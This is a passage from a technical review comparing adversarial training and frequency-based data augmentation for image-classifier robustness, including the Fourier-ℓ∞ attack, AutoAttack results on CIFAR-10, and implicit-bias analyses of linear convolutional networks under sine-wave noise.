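Only the first four rows share a training set-up. But the ordinary networks in the other two papers score 73.7% and 74.0% on CIFAR-10-C, close to the 74.6% here, and Modas and colleagues also measured 88.6% for AugMix, so differences in set-up are unlikely to explain the four-point gap between AFA and RLAT. On ImageNet-100, the two papers may use different classes, but PRIME gains 22 points over its own baseline, far more than RLAT's 1.3.

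The two defences also differ in which corruptions they help against. PRIME improved accuracy on fog and contrast, whereas adversarial training lowered accuracy on both at every limit in the table.

*Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021) brings adversarial search closer to augmentation. Its method, AdversarialAugment, passes each training image through an image-to-image network, such as one that sharpens or compresses pictures, and uses gradients to adjust that network's weights so that its output raises the classifier's loss. The adjustment in each layer may not exceed a fixed fraction of the original weights' size. The search can therefore produce blurs and colour shifts that would exceed a small limit on pixel changes.

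Combined with other augmentations, AdversarialAugment reached an error of 7.83% on CIFAR-10-C. Calian and colleagues list 8.11% for DeepAugment, which randomly perturbs similar networks, and 10.90% for AugMix. HybridAugment++ reached 7.9% with its best architecture and no adversarial search. The classifiers differ, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little. AFA also matched AugMax, the adversarial version of AugMix, when both used the same loss. Both comparisons suggest that searching for harmful images adds little robustness to common corruptions once the random augmentations are varied enough.

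Calian and colleagues also list an error of 23.51% for perceptual adversarial training, an earlier method that uses LPIPS. Kireev and colleagues used a smaller limit in a fast version of the same method and got an error of about 19%. The difference may come partly from the architecture, but it fits Kireev and colleagues' finding that limits chosen for attacks are too large for corruptions.

### An attack with a limit on every frequency

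Spectral augmentation is best suited to sine-wave attacks. AugSVF's error under the worst wave of norm 4 was 44% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training also helps against high-frequency waves of that norm, but the 2019 heat maps do not give its error under the worst wave, so we cannot tell from them which defence resists a single-frequency attack better.

Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, test a different threat, the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack. This attack can change all frequencies at once, but the magnitude of each Fourier coefficient of the perturbation is limited to ε. They designed it after proving that certain linear convolutional networks are as robust as possible to such perturbations.

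Each step of the attack works as follows:

1. The program computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels.
2. It takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, ĝ.
3. At every frequency, it keeps the phase of ĝ and sets the magnitude to the limit:

δ̂(u,v) = ε · ĝ(u,v) / |ĝ(u,v)|

4. It transforms δ̂ back into pixel values and adds the result to the image.

When the attack takes several steps, the program also shrinks any coefficient of the total perturbation that exceeds ε.

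The third step follows from the effect of a small perturbation on the loss. With a Fourier transform scaled to preserve the ℓ2 norm, the change is approximately

Σ |ĝ(u,v)| · |δ̂(u,v)| · cos θ(u,v)

where θ(u,v) is the difference in phase between the perturbation and the gradient. Each term is largest when the phases match and the coefficient reaches its limit. The total is then ε · Σ|ĝ(u,v)|, or ε times the Fourier-ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

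With this scaling and ε = 8/255, a perturbation that reaches the Fourier limit at every frequency has a norm of 1.0 per channel on a 32×32 image, the same as an attack that moves every pixel by the full 8/255. A single wave within the Fourier limit has a norm of at most 0.044, about a twentieth that of the weakest waves in the usual heat maps. The Fourier-ℓ∞ attack therefore depends on combining hundreds of waves, each far too faint to have much effect alone.

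The waves' crests can also all meet at a single pixel, which can turn it from black to white while barely affecting the rest of the image. This helps explain why Faghri and colleagues' perturbations concentrate around details of the object, whereas perturbations with a per-pixel limit look like random noise.

An attacker can also limit the perturbation at each frequency separately. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, attacks confined to high frequencies succeeded with smaller limits than attacks confined to low ones. In one of Faghri and colleagues' examples, the low-frequency attack needed a limit of 50/255.

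### Adversarially trained networks under the Fourier attack

Faghri and colleagues applied the attack to CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. They tested one ordinary network, ten adversarially trained with a per-pixel limit on the perturbation, eight adversarially trained with an ℓ2 limit, and six trained to resist image corruptions. These six include AugMix networks, one network trained with Gaussian noise, and two that Kireev and colleagues trained with RLAT.

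For each network, Faghri and colleagues looked for the largest ε at which accuracy stayed within one percentage point of clean accuracy. They raised ε from 0 to 8/255 in increments of 0.5/255 and ran a 20-step attack at each value. By this measure, the networks trained for corruptions were about as robust as those trained adversarially. At ε = 20/255, all the networks had almost zero accuracy.

The near-tie is limited evidence about how the two defences compare, because the measure records when accuracy starts to fall but not how fast it falls afterwards. Two networks with the same score could differ widely in accuracy at ε = 8/255. The test at 20/255, where accuracy collapses, is also severe, because the perturbation can have 2.5 times the norm of the strongest one used in ordinary adversarial training. The experiment does show that standard adversarial training gives no lasting protection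 against an attacker whose perturbations are limited in a different way.

This evidence is also only indirect for spectral augmentation, since none of the networks was trained with sine waves or PRIME. The networks date from 2019 to 2021, so the results do not cover later adversarially trained ones.

### Gradient-based attacks on augmented networks

Adversarial training's clearest advantage is against the attacks it trains on. Kireev and colleagues found that ℓ2 adversarial training, RLAT and fast perceptual adversarial training all made CIFAR-10 networks substantially more robust to ℓ2 attacks with limits between 0.05 and 0.5 than ordinary training did. Random augmentation does not give comparable protection. Calian and colleagues describe both AugMix and DeepAugment as generalising poorly to adversarial attacks.

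Kuiper's bachelor's thesis has the most detailed figures for sine-wave training. It uses AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which follows the gradient and adjusts its step size automatically, and one of these aims for a particular wrong class. FAB uses gradients to find the smallest change that causes an error, and Square changes random square patches without using gradients. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with attacks limited to a change of 8/255 per pixel.

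| Training | Clean | Auto-PGD | Targeted Auto-PGD | FAB | Square | Full suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 59.19 | 0.00 |
| AFA | 94.69 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 1.13 | 76.92 | 0.27 |
| PRIME | 94.37 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 1.02 | 70.37 | 0.27 |
| PRIME and AFA | 94.54 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.21 | 72.18 | 0.46 |
| TrivialAugment | 96.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 59.30 | 0.00 |
| TrivialAugment and AFA | 96.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 72.80 | 0.00 |

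No network keeps even half a per cent of its accuracy under the full suite. Kuiper also weakened the attacks to save time, using 10 steps instead of 100 for the gradient-based attacks and 150 attempts per image instead of 5,000 for Square. A complete test could therefore only lower these figures. The weaker settings hardly affect the conclusion about the gradient-based attacks, which succeed almost every time anyway, but they make the gains against Square unreliable.

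At perturbation limits below about 5/255, the network trained with AFA alone was the most robust of the six, and its accuracy fell more slowly than the ordinary network's as the limit grew. *Effectiveness of Fourier-basis noise on improving adversarial robustness* (Sun, 2023), another bachelor's thesis from Twente, also reports that networks trained with Fourier-basis noise were more robust than a baseline to two gradient-based attacks. An attacker therefore needs a larger perturbation to fool a network trained on waves, but still one well below 8/255.

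Kuiper also compared the frequency content of the successful perturbations, on a scale from 0 at the centre of the spectrum to 32 at the corners. Against the AFA network, Auto-PGD used more energy between 10 and 22 than it did against the ordinary network, and less between 4 and 10 and above 22. He suggests that AFA protects low and high frequencies but not middle ones. The attack may also have shifted to the middle frequencies because the others no longer worked well.

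### Why training on random waves is not enough

The formula for the change in the loss shows how a network can resist each individual wave but still fail against an optimised perturbation. Suppose a network for 32×32 colour images is equally sensitive to every frequency, with |ĝ| = 1. Adding a wave of norm 1 to each colour channel, with the most harmful phase, raises the loss by about 4.2. A Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbation with ε = 8/255 has almost the same total energy but raises the loss by about 96, because all 3,072 of its coefficients contribute to the increase.

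Spectral augmentation can lower the peaks in a network's sensitivity until its Fourier heat map is even, with no especially harmful frequency. But the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack depends on the sum of sensitivities over all frequencies, which can stay large after the peaks have gone.

Random perturbations are also inefficient at exposing a weakness. In D dimensions, a random perturbation of norm r typically changes the loss about as much as an optimised one of norm r/√D. For CIFAR-10, √D is about 55. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore has a norm of about 5.5 and should affect the loss about as much as an optimised perturbation of norm 0.1. Kireev and colleagues' best settings fit this estimate. Corruption accuracy was highest with an ℓ2 limit of 0.1 in adversarial training and with a standard deviation of 0.1 in noise training that left half of the images clean.

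A perturbation within 8/255 per pixel can have a norm of 1.7. Random noise would need a norm of about 96 to have a similar effect, enough to hide the picture completely. The estimate treats the loss as linear, so the exact number means little for a real network. But it shows that stronger random waves cannot replace the search for a harmful direction, because the images would become unrecognisable long before the training covered the attack.

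The same reasoning applies to random filters and mixed amplitude spectra, because these methods also choose their changes without regard to the network's gradients.

### Clean accuracy and training cost

How much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy depends on the perturbation limit. In the 2019 comparison, it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96% to 87%. With the small limits used by Kireev and colleagues, the loss is at most 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 points on ImageNet-100. AFA and PRIME change a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than a point.

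Small limits also make training faster, because a single gradient step is enough. At limits of 8/255 and above, Kireev and colleagues used ten steps to prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist single-step attacks but stays vulnerable to multi-step ones. Training with ten steps takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, while training with one step takes about twice as much.

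On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 0.8 hours, single-step adversarial training 1.3, RLAT 1.8 and fast perceptual adversarial training 9.4. On ImageNet-100, ordinary training took 3.9 hours, single-step adversarial training 5.8 and RLAT 6.2. AFA needs about twice as much computation as ordinary training, and AugMix with its consistency loss needs three times as much. For common corruptions, adversarial training thus takes no more computation than these augmentations, but it is less effective.

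Finding the right limit takes further computation, since each candidate requires training a new network. The best limit also depends on the purpose. Faghri and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network was most robust to an attack when trained with the same limit as the attack. A network trained with 1/255 to resist corruptions is therefore a poor defence against attacks of 8/255, and one trained with 8/255 loses most of the gain on corruptions.

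### Combining the two

Kireev and colleagues added RLAT to several augmentations and tuned RLAT's limit separately for each. In the table, Stylized ImageNet means adding images repainted in the style of other pictures, and ANT (adversarial noise training) uses a second network that learns to generate harmful noise. The values are corruption accuracy in per cent, first without RLAT and then with it.

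| Augmentation | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 → 84.1 | 47.5 → 48.8 |
| DeepAugment | 85.3 → 87.8 | – |
| AugMix | 86.6 → 88.5 | 52.3 → 54.8 |
| AugMix, consistency loss | 88.6 → 89.6 | 59.3 → 61.1 |
| Stylized ImageNet | – | 53.7 → 54.3 |
| ANT | – | 57.7 → 58.3 |

RLAT improves every augmentation in the table. On CIFAR-10-C, it adds less as the augmentation gets stronger, from 9.5 points with no augmentation to 1.0 with the complete AugMix. But on ImageNet-100-C, it adds more to AugMix than it does on its own. RLAT lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 88.4% to 87.1% when AugMix uses the consistency loss, but barely lowers it when AugMix does not.

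RLAT also makes the networks' confidence more reliable on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10-C, the average gap between confidence and accuracy falls from 16.6% to 9.9% with RLAT alone, and from 6.9% to 4.5% when Kireev and colleagues add RLAT to AugMix without the consistency loss. On clean images, however, RLAT alone widens the gap from 2.9% to 4.0%.

Adversarial training can be combined with AugMix without using a perceptual distance. With AugMix's consistency loss removed, the combination reaches 87.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C when adversarial perturbations are limited per pixel and 88.3% when they are limited in ℓ2 norm, compared with 88.5% when AugMix is combined with RLAT, which uses a perceptual distance.

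None of these combinations includes sine waves or PRIME's filters, and all use perturbation limits suited to corruptions. They show that the two defences can reinforce each other on common corruptions, but not that a combined network would also resist standard attacks. Testing this would require training a network on AFA or PRIME images together with adversarial perturbations of 8/255. AFA already normalises its striped copies separately, so it could do the same for adversarial copies.

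AdvProp, an earlier method, uses separate normalisation for adversarial images alone. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, it scored 82.9% on CIFAR-10-C, about the same as ordinary adversarial training with a per-pixel limit. But it kept 94.7% accuracy on clean images and 88.2% on fog, where adversarial training with an ℓ2 limit fell to 77.5%. Separate normalisation might therefore let a combined network avoid some of the accuracy loss that adversarial training causes on fog.

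## Does sine-wave noise change the frequency bias of a linear convolutional network?

Networks trained with sine-wave noise resist it far better than ordinary networks do, but test results alone do not show why. The training may remove a network's bias toward a few frequencies, or it may only keep that bias from affecting the network's predictions. Nobody can settle this by calculation for a deep nonlinear network. For a linear convolutional network, the implicit bias has an exact mathematical form, so we can calculate how sine-wave noise changes it.

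### The theorem

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, study a two-layer network. The first layer convolves the input with a filter u as wide as the input, wrapping around at the border. The second layer takes a weighted sum of the result, with weights z. The proofs cover one-dimensional inputs of D values, but the results extend to images.

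Without a nonlinear step, the network's output for an input x is w·x, where the vector w depends only on u and z. The sign of this output gives the label y, which is +1 or −1. Every w is possible, so the network can represent any linear classifier, and the architecture affects only which one gradient descent finds.

The training loss is the sum of exp(−y·(w·x)) over the training images. The theorem assumes that the data are linearly separable, meaning that some w labels every training image correctly. The loss then approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so the theorem describes the direction of w and not its length. It holds for almost all separable datasets and almost all starting weights, with small enough steps, provided that

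1. the loss tends to zero,
2. the weights settle into a direction that labels every training image correctly by a positive margin,
3. the phases of the Fourier coefficients of w settle, and
4. the gradient of the loss with respect to w settles into a direction.

Then w converges in direction to the solution of

minimise ‖ŵ‖₁ = Σ |ŵ_k| subject to yₙ·(w·xₙ) ≥ 1 for every training image n

Here ŵ_k is the Fourier coefficient of w at frequency k, with the transform scaled to preserve the ℓ2 norm. Gunasekar and colleagues assume, without proof, that training meets the four conditions.

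The Fourier-ℓ1 norm appears because convolution multiplies Fourier coefficients. Each ŵ_k is the product of a filter coefficient û_k and an output coefficient ẑ_k. Gradient descent on this loss tends towards weights with a small sum of squares relative to the margins, and the cheapest way to produce a given product is to make both factors equally large:

|û_k|² + |ẑ_k|² ≥ 2·|û_k|·|ẑ_k| = 2·|ŵ_k|

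Summed over all frequencies, the smallest sum of squared network weights that can produce a classifier w is therefore 2‖ŵ‖₁. In a fully connected linear network of any depth, gradient descent instead favours the smallest ordinary norm ‖w‖₂. Splitting a coefficient of 1 into two coefficients of ½ leaves the ℓ1 norm at 1 but reduces the sum of squares from 1 to ½. Minimizing the ℓ2 norm thus favours spreading the weight over many frequencies, while minimizing the ℓ1 norm does not.

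More convolutional layers strengthen the preference for few frequencies. With L layers, the penalty on a coefficient is L·|ŵ_k|^(2/L). In a network of four layers, a coefficient of 1 has a penalty of 4, while two coefficients of ½ have a combined penalty of 5.7. For more than two layers, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point of this penalty, which may not be its minimum.

Under the theorem, the network favours the frequencies that give the largest margin for their weight. These depend on the data and need not be low. This differs from spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn slowly varying functions first. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) distinguishes spectral bias, which concerns how fast a network's output changes with its input, from spatial frequency, which is a property of the image. Which spatial frequencies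 a network learns first depends on the dataset.

### Many faint waves against one strong wave

Faghri and colleagues use the theorem to prove a corollary about robustness. Against a linear classifier, the worst Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbation δ, whose coefficients may each have a magnitude of up to ε, lowers the score by

max |w·δ| = ε · Σ |ŵ_k| = ε · ‖ŵ‖₁

A training image with a margin of at least 1 keeps its label as long as ε is below 1/‖ŵ‖₁. Minimising ‖ŵ‖₁ makes this limit as large as possible, so ordinary gradient descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network converges to the linear classifier that is most robust to Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks. The corollary covers only the training images, and the best possible limit may still be small.

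A single-frequency attack exploits a different property. A wave of norm v occupies two mirrored cells of the spectrum, each with magnitude v/√2. With the most harmful phase and frequency, it changes the score by

√2 · v · max |ŵ_k|

The attacker's best choice is the frequency with the largest coefficient, and the other coefficients do not matter. Suppose two classifiers have a Fourier-ℓ1 norm of 1, but the first puts all its weight on one wave and the second spreads its weight evenly over 500. The worst wave changes the first classifier's score by 0.71·v and the second's by only 0.0014·v. A Fourier-ℓ∞ attack changes both scores by the same amount, ε.

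This is an instance of duality between norms. When a perturbation's Fourier coefficients are each limited in magnitude, robustness requires the magnitudes of the coefficients in w to have a small sum. If the limit is on the sum of the perturbation's magnitudes, the largest magnitude in w must be small. Faghri and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis, by Caro and co-workers, of implicit robustness to perturbations with a limited Fourier-ℓ1 norm. The theorem does not support this hypothesis, because the best attack on a linear classifier under that limit is a single wave, and a preference for a small Fourier-ℓ1 norm in w can produce the concentrated weights that a single wave exploits.

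### Squared loss: a penalty on each frequency

The effect of augmentation is easiest to calculate for squared loss, (w·x − y)². Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, study linear models trained on random versions g(x) of each example. If the random changes average to zero, the expected loss is

E(w·g(x) − y)² = (w·x − y)² + wᵀCw

where C is the covariance of the changes. Augmentation therefore acts like an added penalty on w. For white Gaussian noise of variance σ² per pixel, the penalty is σ²‖w‖², which statisticians call ridge or Tikhonov regularisation. Lin and colleagues trace the equivalence to classical work, usually credited to Bishop in 1995.

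What follows for sine waves is a new calculation and not a published result. Suppose training adds a wave of norm v with a random phase, and p_k is the probability of drawing cell k of the spectrum. The wave changes the score by √2·v·|ŵ_k|·cos θ, where θ is a random angle. Since cos² θ averages one half, the penalty is

v² · Σ p_k · |ŵ_k|²

AugSVF draws only the phases 0, 120 and 240 degrees, but cos² θ still averages exactly one half over these three. If the strength varies, its mean square replaces v². Clipping the pixel values would add a correction.

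With squared loss, the penalty on a linear model depends only on the average power of the noise at each frequency. Gaussian noise, which contains every wave at once, therefore has the same effect as adding sine waves one at a time, provided its average power matches theirs at each frequency.

The penalty also overrides the implicit bias. If the noise can take every frequency, exactly one w minimises the penalised loss, so convolutional and fully connected networks that reach the minimum are the same classifier. The Fourier-ℓ1 preference can matter only at frequencies that training never samples, where several solutions may fit equally well.

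The penalty on each coefficient depends on how the training program samples the waves. AugSVF samples all D cells with equal probability, so the penalty is (v²/D)·‖w‖², the same as for white noise of equal total energy. AFA draws the frequency magnitude f uniformly. The number of cells at distance f from the centre grows in proportion to f, so the penalty on each coefficient falls as 1/f. A coefficient at 2 cycles therefore has eight times the penalty of one at 16 cycles.

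Even this kind of sampling suppresses fine detail more than coarse shape, because natural images have so much more energy at low frequencies. If S_k is the average power of the images at frequency k and different frequencies are uncorrelated, the penalty multiplies each coefficient of the noise-free solution by

S_k / (S_k + v²·p_k)

Suppose the images have a power of 64 at 2 cycles and 1 at 16 cycles. White noise with a power of 1 at both frequencies leaves 98% of the coefficient at 2 cycles and 50% of the coefficient at 16 cycles. If the noise instead has powers of 8 and 1, as it does when f is sampled uniformly, it leaves 89% and 50%.

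PRIME's random filters change an image in proportion to its own spectrum. The same calculation shows that, given enough images whose statistics do not depend on position, such changes shrink every coefficient of w by the same factor, which leaves every predicted label unchanged. Lin and colleagues similarly note that doubling all pixel values halves the learned weights without affecting the labels. Yet random filters alone raised corruption accuracy by 14 points in the PRIME experiments, so the squared-loss model does not capture whatever makes them useful to deep networks.

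Lin and colleagues describe augmentation as generally equivalent to changing the data's spectrum and then applying ridge regression. Noise of equal power everywhere adds a constant to the spectrum, whereas randomly masking pixels makes it more even. In regression with more variables than examples, evening out the spectrum can increase the error because it obscures which directions carry the signal. In classification, this harm often disappears because only the sign of the score matters.

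### Exponential loss: the same norm with tighter constraints

Image classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which behaves like exponential loss once the predictions are confident. Here the theorem applies directly, because each augmented copy is simply another training image. The next step is again a new calculation. If the set of augmented images is finite, includes the most harmful phases and is still linearly separable, gradient descent converges in direction to the solution of

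minimise ‖ŵ‖₁ subject to yₙ·(w·xₙ) − √2·v·max |ŵ_k| ≥ 1 for every n

The network still favours classifiers with the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm. Sine-wave noise only tightens the constraints by excluding classifiers that a single wave could push too close to an error.

As training continues, the images with the smallest margins dominate the loss, so a rare harmful wave eventually counts as much as a common one. The sampling probabilities therefore don't affect the limit, where random sine-wave training gives the same result as adversarial training against the worst single wave.

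*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) reports a related result that supports this division between norm and constraints. It compares two kinds of linear classifier trained on adversarial perturbations. Plain linear models tend towards small ℓ2 norms, while diagonal networks, in which each weight of the classifier is a product of several trained weights, tend towards small ℓ1 norms. The architecture still determines the preferred norm when training includes perturbations. A linear convolutional network is a diagonal network in the Fourier basis, so its Fourier coefficients should also tend towards a small ℓ1 norm under such training.

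### An example with three frequencies

A small constructed example shows how tighter constraints can change the solution. Describe each image by three real numbers, its strengths at three frequencies with fixed phases. There are two training images, a = (2, 1, 1) with label +1 and −a with label −1. A wave of strength v changes one of the three numbers by v in either direction. Because the phases are fixed, the factor √2 disappears, and the problem is

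minimise ‖w‖₁ subject to a·w ≥ 1 + v·max |w|

Let t be the weight on the first frequency, which is the largest, and s the total weight on the other two. At the solution the constraint holds with equality, so 2t + s = 1 + v·t. Substituting for s gives

‖w‖₁ = t + s = 1 + (v − 1)·t

When v is below 1, a larger t gives a smaller norm, so the best solution puts all its weight on the first frequency, with t = 1/(2 − v). When v is between 1 and 4, a smaller t gives a smaller norm. Since t must remain the largest weight, the best solution spreads the weight equally, with 1/(4 − v) on each frequency. At v = 1, both solutions have the same norm. At v = 4, the augmented images are no longer separable.

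The wave strength needed to reverse a label is a·w / max |w|, and the Fourier-ℓ∞ limit is a·w / ‖w‖₁. The table compares these solutions with the ℓ2 solution.

| Training | Direction of w | Single wave needed | Fourier-ℓ∞ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, v below 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Fully connected, no waves | (2, 1, 1) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Convolutional, v between 1 and 4 | (1, 1, 1) | 4 | 1.33 |

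Strong waves double the classifier's tolerance of a single wave but reduce its tolerance of many simultaneous waves by a third. Weak waves don't change the classifier's direction. The switch from concentrated to spread weight occurs before the concentrated classifier makes any mistakes. For v between 1 and 2, it still labels every augmented image correctly, but it would need a larger Fourier-ℓ1 norm than a classifier with spread weight to meet the required margin.

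In a fully connected network, the ratio of the first weight to each of the others falls gradually from 2 to 1 as v rises from 0 to 1. For v of 1 or more, its weight vector points in the same direction as the convolutional network's, because the constraints are then strict enough for the two different implicit biases to lead to the same classifier.

With squared loss, the weights in the same example depend on how often each wave is sampled. Each weight is proportional to a_k/p_k, so equal sampling gives (2, 1, 1) for any positive v. Sampling the first frequency twice as often as each of the others gives (1, 1, 1).

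With exponential loss, sine waves compensate for the network's frequency bias without removing it. If training continued without them, the constraints would return to their original form. The theorem predicts that the classifier would then eventually move back to the first frequency, because the limit does not depend on the starting weights. To test whether a deep network does the same, one could train it with sine waves, continue training without them, and redraw the heat map at intervals.

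The predicted loss of Fourier-ℓ∞ robustness also needs a test on deep networks. Kuiper's gradient-based attacks could not reveal such a loss, because they defeated the ordinary network as well. Running the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack with small perturbation limits on networks with and without sine-wave training would be more informative.

### Training time and separability

Actual training stops long before the limit. One more new calculation shows what happens on the way there. If every phase is equally likely, the average exponential loss over random waves is

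exp(−y·(w·x)) · Σ p_k · I₀(√2·v·|ŵ_k|)

where I₀ is a modified Bessel function. For small z, I₀(z) is about 1 + z²/4, so the sum is about 1 + ½·v²·Σ p_k·|ŵ_k|². Early in training, when the weights are small, the waves therefore act as the same frequency-weighted penalty as under squared loss. For large z, I₀ grows almost exponentially, and the largest coefficient dominates.

A rare wave starts to dominate only when it can change the score by a large amount, about 8 for a wave that appears in one of 500 training images. On the usual logistic scale, a change of 8 moves a probability from 50% to 99.97%. Before that point, common waves have more influence than rare ones, so the sampling rule should matter in practice even though it does not affect the limit.

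The Fourier-ℓ1 preference may take even longer to appear. In *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) analyse diagonal networks trained with exponential loss. A network with large starting weights first approaches the ℓ2 solution and only later moves towards the sparse one. Some of the limiting behaviour appears only when the training loss is well below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which no practical training reaches. In simulations with moderate starting weights and realistic losses, the solutions differed from both the ℓ2 and the sparse solutions.

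Faghri and colleagues also found that, on synthetic separable data with more dimensions than examples, a two-layer linear convolutional network approached the maximum Fourier-ℓ∞ robustness only slowly, whereas explicitly penalizing the Fourier-ℓ1 norm achieved it. Faghri (2022) returns to this gap in *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning*, in a chapter based on the same work.

Many earlier results describe gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) extend the analysis to the finite steps and random batches used in practice, for any number of layers. They give sufficient conditions on the step size and quantify how it affects the preference for sparse solutions. Their results are for diagonal networks without sine-wave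 augmentation.

Separability is a harder condition to meet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so a linear classifier is unlikely to label them all correctly. Strong waves make this even less likely. AFA's strengths have no upper limit, so without clipping, some waves would reverse the predicted label under any classifier that uses their frequency. When the data are not separable, the exponential loss generally has its minimum at finite weights, and the sampling probabilities affect the final solution, as they do with squared loss.

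Even for separable data, many frequencies can be active when the Fourier-ℓ1 norm is small. The minimisation has a solution with no more active waves than training images. This bound guarantees sparsity when there are few images, as in the three-frequency example, but not when there are far more images than distinct waves.

### Small filters, colour and nonlinear networks

The theorem also assumes filters as wide as the image, whereas practical networks often use 3×3 filters. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, calculate the smallest sum of squared weights that produces a given w in a two-layer network with filters of width K. For full-width filters, it is 2‖ŵ‖₁, as before. For filters one pixel wide, it is 2√D·‖w‖₂, which involves no preference for particular frequencies. For filters two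 pixels wide, it is

2√D · √( min over α of Σ |ŵ_k|² / (1 + α·cos(2πk/D)) ), with α between −1 and 1

If α is close to 1, the penalty is small for low frequencies and large for high ones, and if α is close to −1, the order is reversed. Within the lightly penalized range, the penalty depends on the squares of the coefficients, so it is smaller when the weight is spread over neighbouring frequencies than when it is concentrated on one. A network with such filters is therefore biased towards a band of low or high frequencies rather than a few isolated ones.

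Such a network would be less vulnerable to sine-wave noise than one with full-width filters, so augmentation would have less to correct. The formula may also match the broad weak regions in many heat maps better than a prediction of isolated weak frequencies would. But it covers only two layers, and a deeper stack of small filters can respond to a large part of the image.

Colour changes the norm in another way. With full-width filters and enough of them, Jagadeesan and colleagues find that the network favours a small value of

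Σ_k √(|ŵ_k,red|² + |ŵ_k,green|² + |ŵ_k,blue|²)

This norm favours networks that use few frequencies, but using all three colours at each of those frequencies increases it only a little. The most harmful wave of a given total strength then has a mixture of colours that matches the network's, so a test limited to grey stripes could miss it. For greyscale images, the number of filters does not affect the norm. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Jagadeesan and colleagues checked this kind of independence but not which frequencies the networks used.

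Gunasekar and colleagues expect networks with nonlinear steps, pooling and several parallel filters to have a bias related to sparsity in frequency, but not exactly the same bias. Networks with one output per class also need a separate analysis. A nonlinear network can respond differently to the same wave in different images, which a linear classifier cannot. The calculations show that augmentation can change a classifier's behaviour without changing its implicit bias, but they do not establish that this happens in a ResNet.

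The optimiser can also change which frequencies the network prefers. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) studies sharpness-aware minimisation, which shifts the weights in a direction that increases the loss before computing each update. One experiment uses a linear convolutional network with 3×3 filters and synthetic data designed so that the low-frequency bands carry a weaker signal than the high-frequency ones. For small values of a parameter α, the trained network emphasised the low bands, and as α increased, the emphasis moved to the high bands. Because the low bands were also the weaker ones, the experiment shows a shift from weak to strong features, not a general preference for low or high frequencies.

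## What the methods share, and which frequencies trained networks still rely on

In the linear analysis, sine-wave noise could change a classifier's weights without removing the underlying bias. Deep networks have no formula like the one in that analysis, so researchers have to infer from measurements which frequencies the networks rely on. The effect of training on this reliance may depend on how each method changes the image. The table covers only the spectral part of each method.

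| Method | Change to the spectrum | Frequencies covered | Depends on the image | Closest test data | Extra layers or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Additive | All at once, equally strong | No | Noise corruptions | None |
| AugSVF | Additive, then diluted | Single waves, each frequency equally likely | No | Sine waves in ImageNet-C-bar | Consistency loss |
| AFA | Additive | One wave per colour channel, each coarse wave more often than each fine one | No | Sine waves in ImageNet-C-bar | Second loss term; auxiliary normalisation in convolutional networks |
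| PRIME's filters | Multiplicative | All, with smoothly varying gains | Yes, in proportion to its spectrum | Frost and fog, after blending | Optional consistency loss |
| APR | Amplitudes replaced | All | Yes | Contrast | None |
| HybridAugment++ | Amplitudes replaced, fine detail exchanged | All | Yes | Contrast | Loss on original and augmented images |
| FourierMix | Multiplicative, with phase shifts | All, independently | Yes, in proportion to its spectrum | Noise in CIFAR-10-F | Two-level consistency loss |
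| D-GAP | Amplitudes mixed | Low and middle | Yes, and on the network's gradients | Unlabelled images from the test source | None, but extra gradient computation |

All these methods change an image's frequency content but keep its label, so the network has to give the same answer even when the change damages a frequency it uses. It can do this by relying on other frequencies or by learning to recognise the same features despite the damage. Both solutions lower the training loss, and no method in the table directly rewards using a wider range of frequencies.

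### Tolerating noise and losing a preference

Three measurements help tell these solutions apart. Heat-map error is the error rate on images with added waves. Fourier sensitivity is how strongly the output or the loss responds to a small change at each frequency. Filtered accuracy is the accuracy on images that keep only some of their frequencies.

A small constructed example shows how heat-map error can improve while the other two stay the same. Two classes differ only at three fine frequencies, each with strength +1 in one class and −1 in the other. A plain network adds the three strengths and classifies by the sign of the total. A capped network first limits each strength to between −1.5 and +1.5, then does the same.

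For a clean image of the positive class, both networks have a score of 3. Adding a wave that lowers one of the strengths by 5, from 1 to −4, reduces the plain network's score to −2, so it misclassifies the image. The capped network counts the −4 as −1.5, so its score is 0.5 and its answer is still correct.

The capped network has a better heat map but still relies on the fine frequencies. A small change at any of the three frequencies affects both networks' scores equally, so their Fourier sensitivity on clean images is the same. Both networks classify perfectly when only the fine frequencies remain and perform at chance when only the coarse ones remain.

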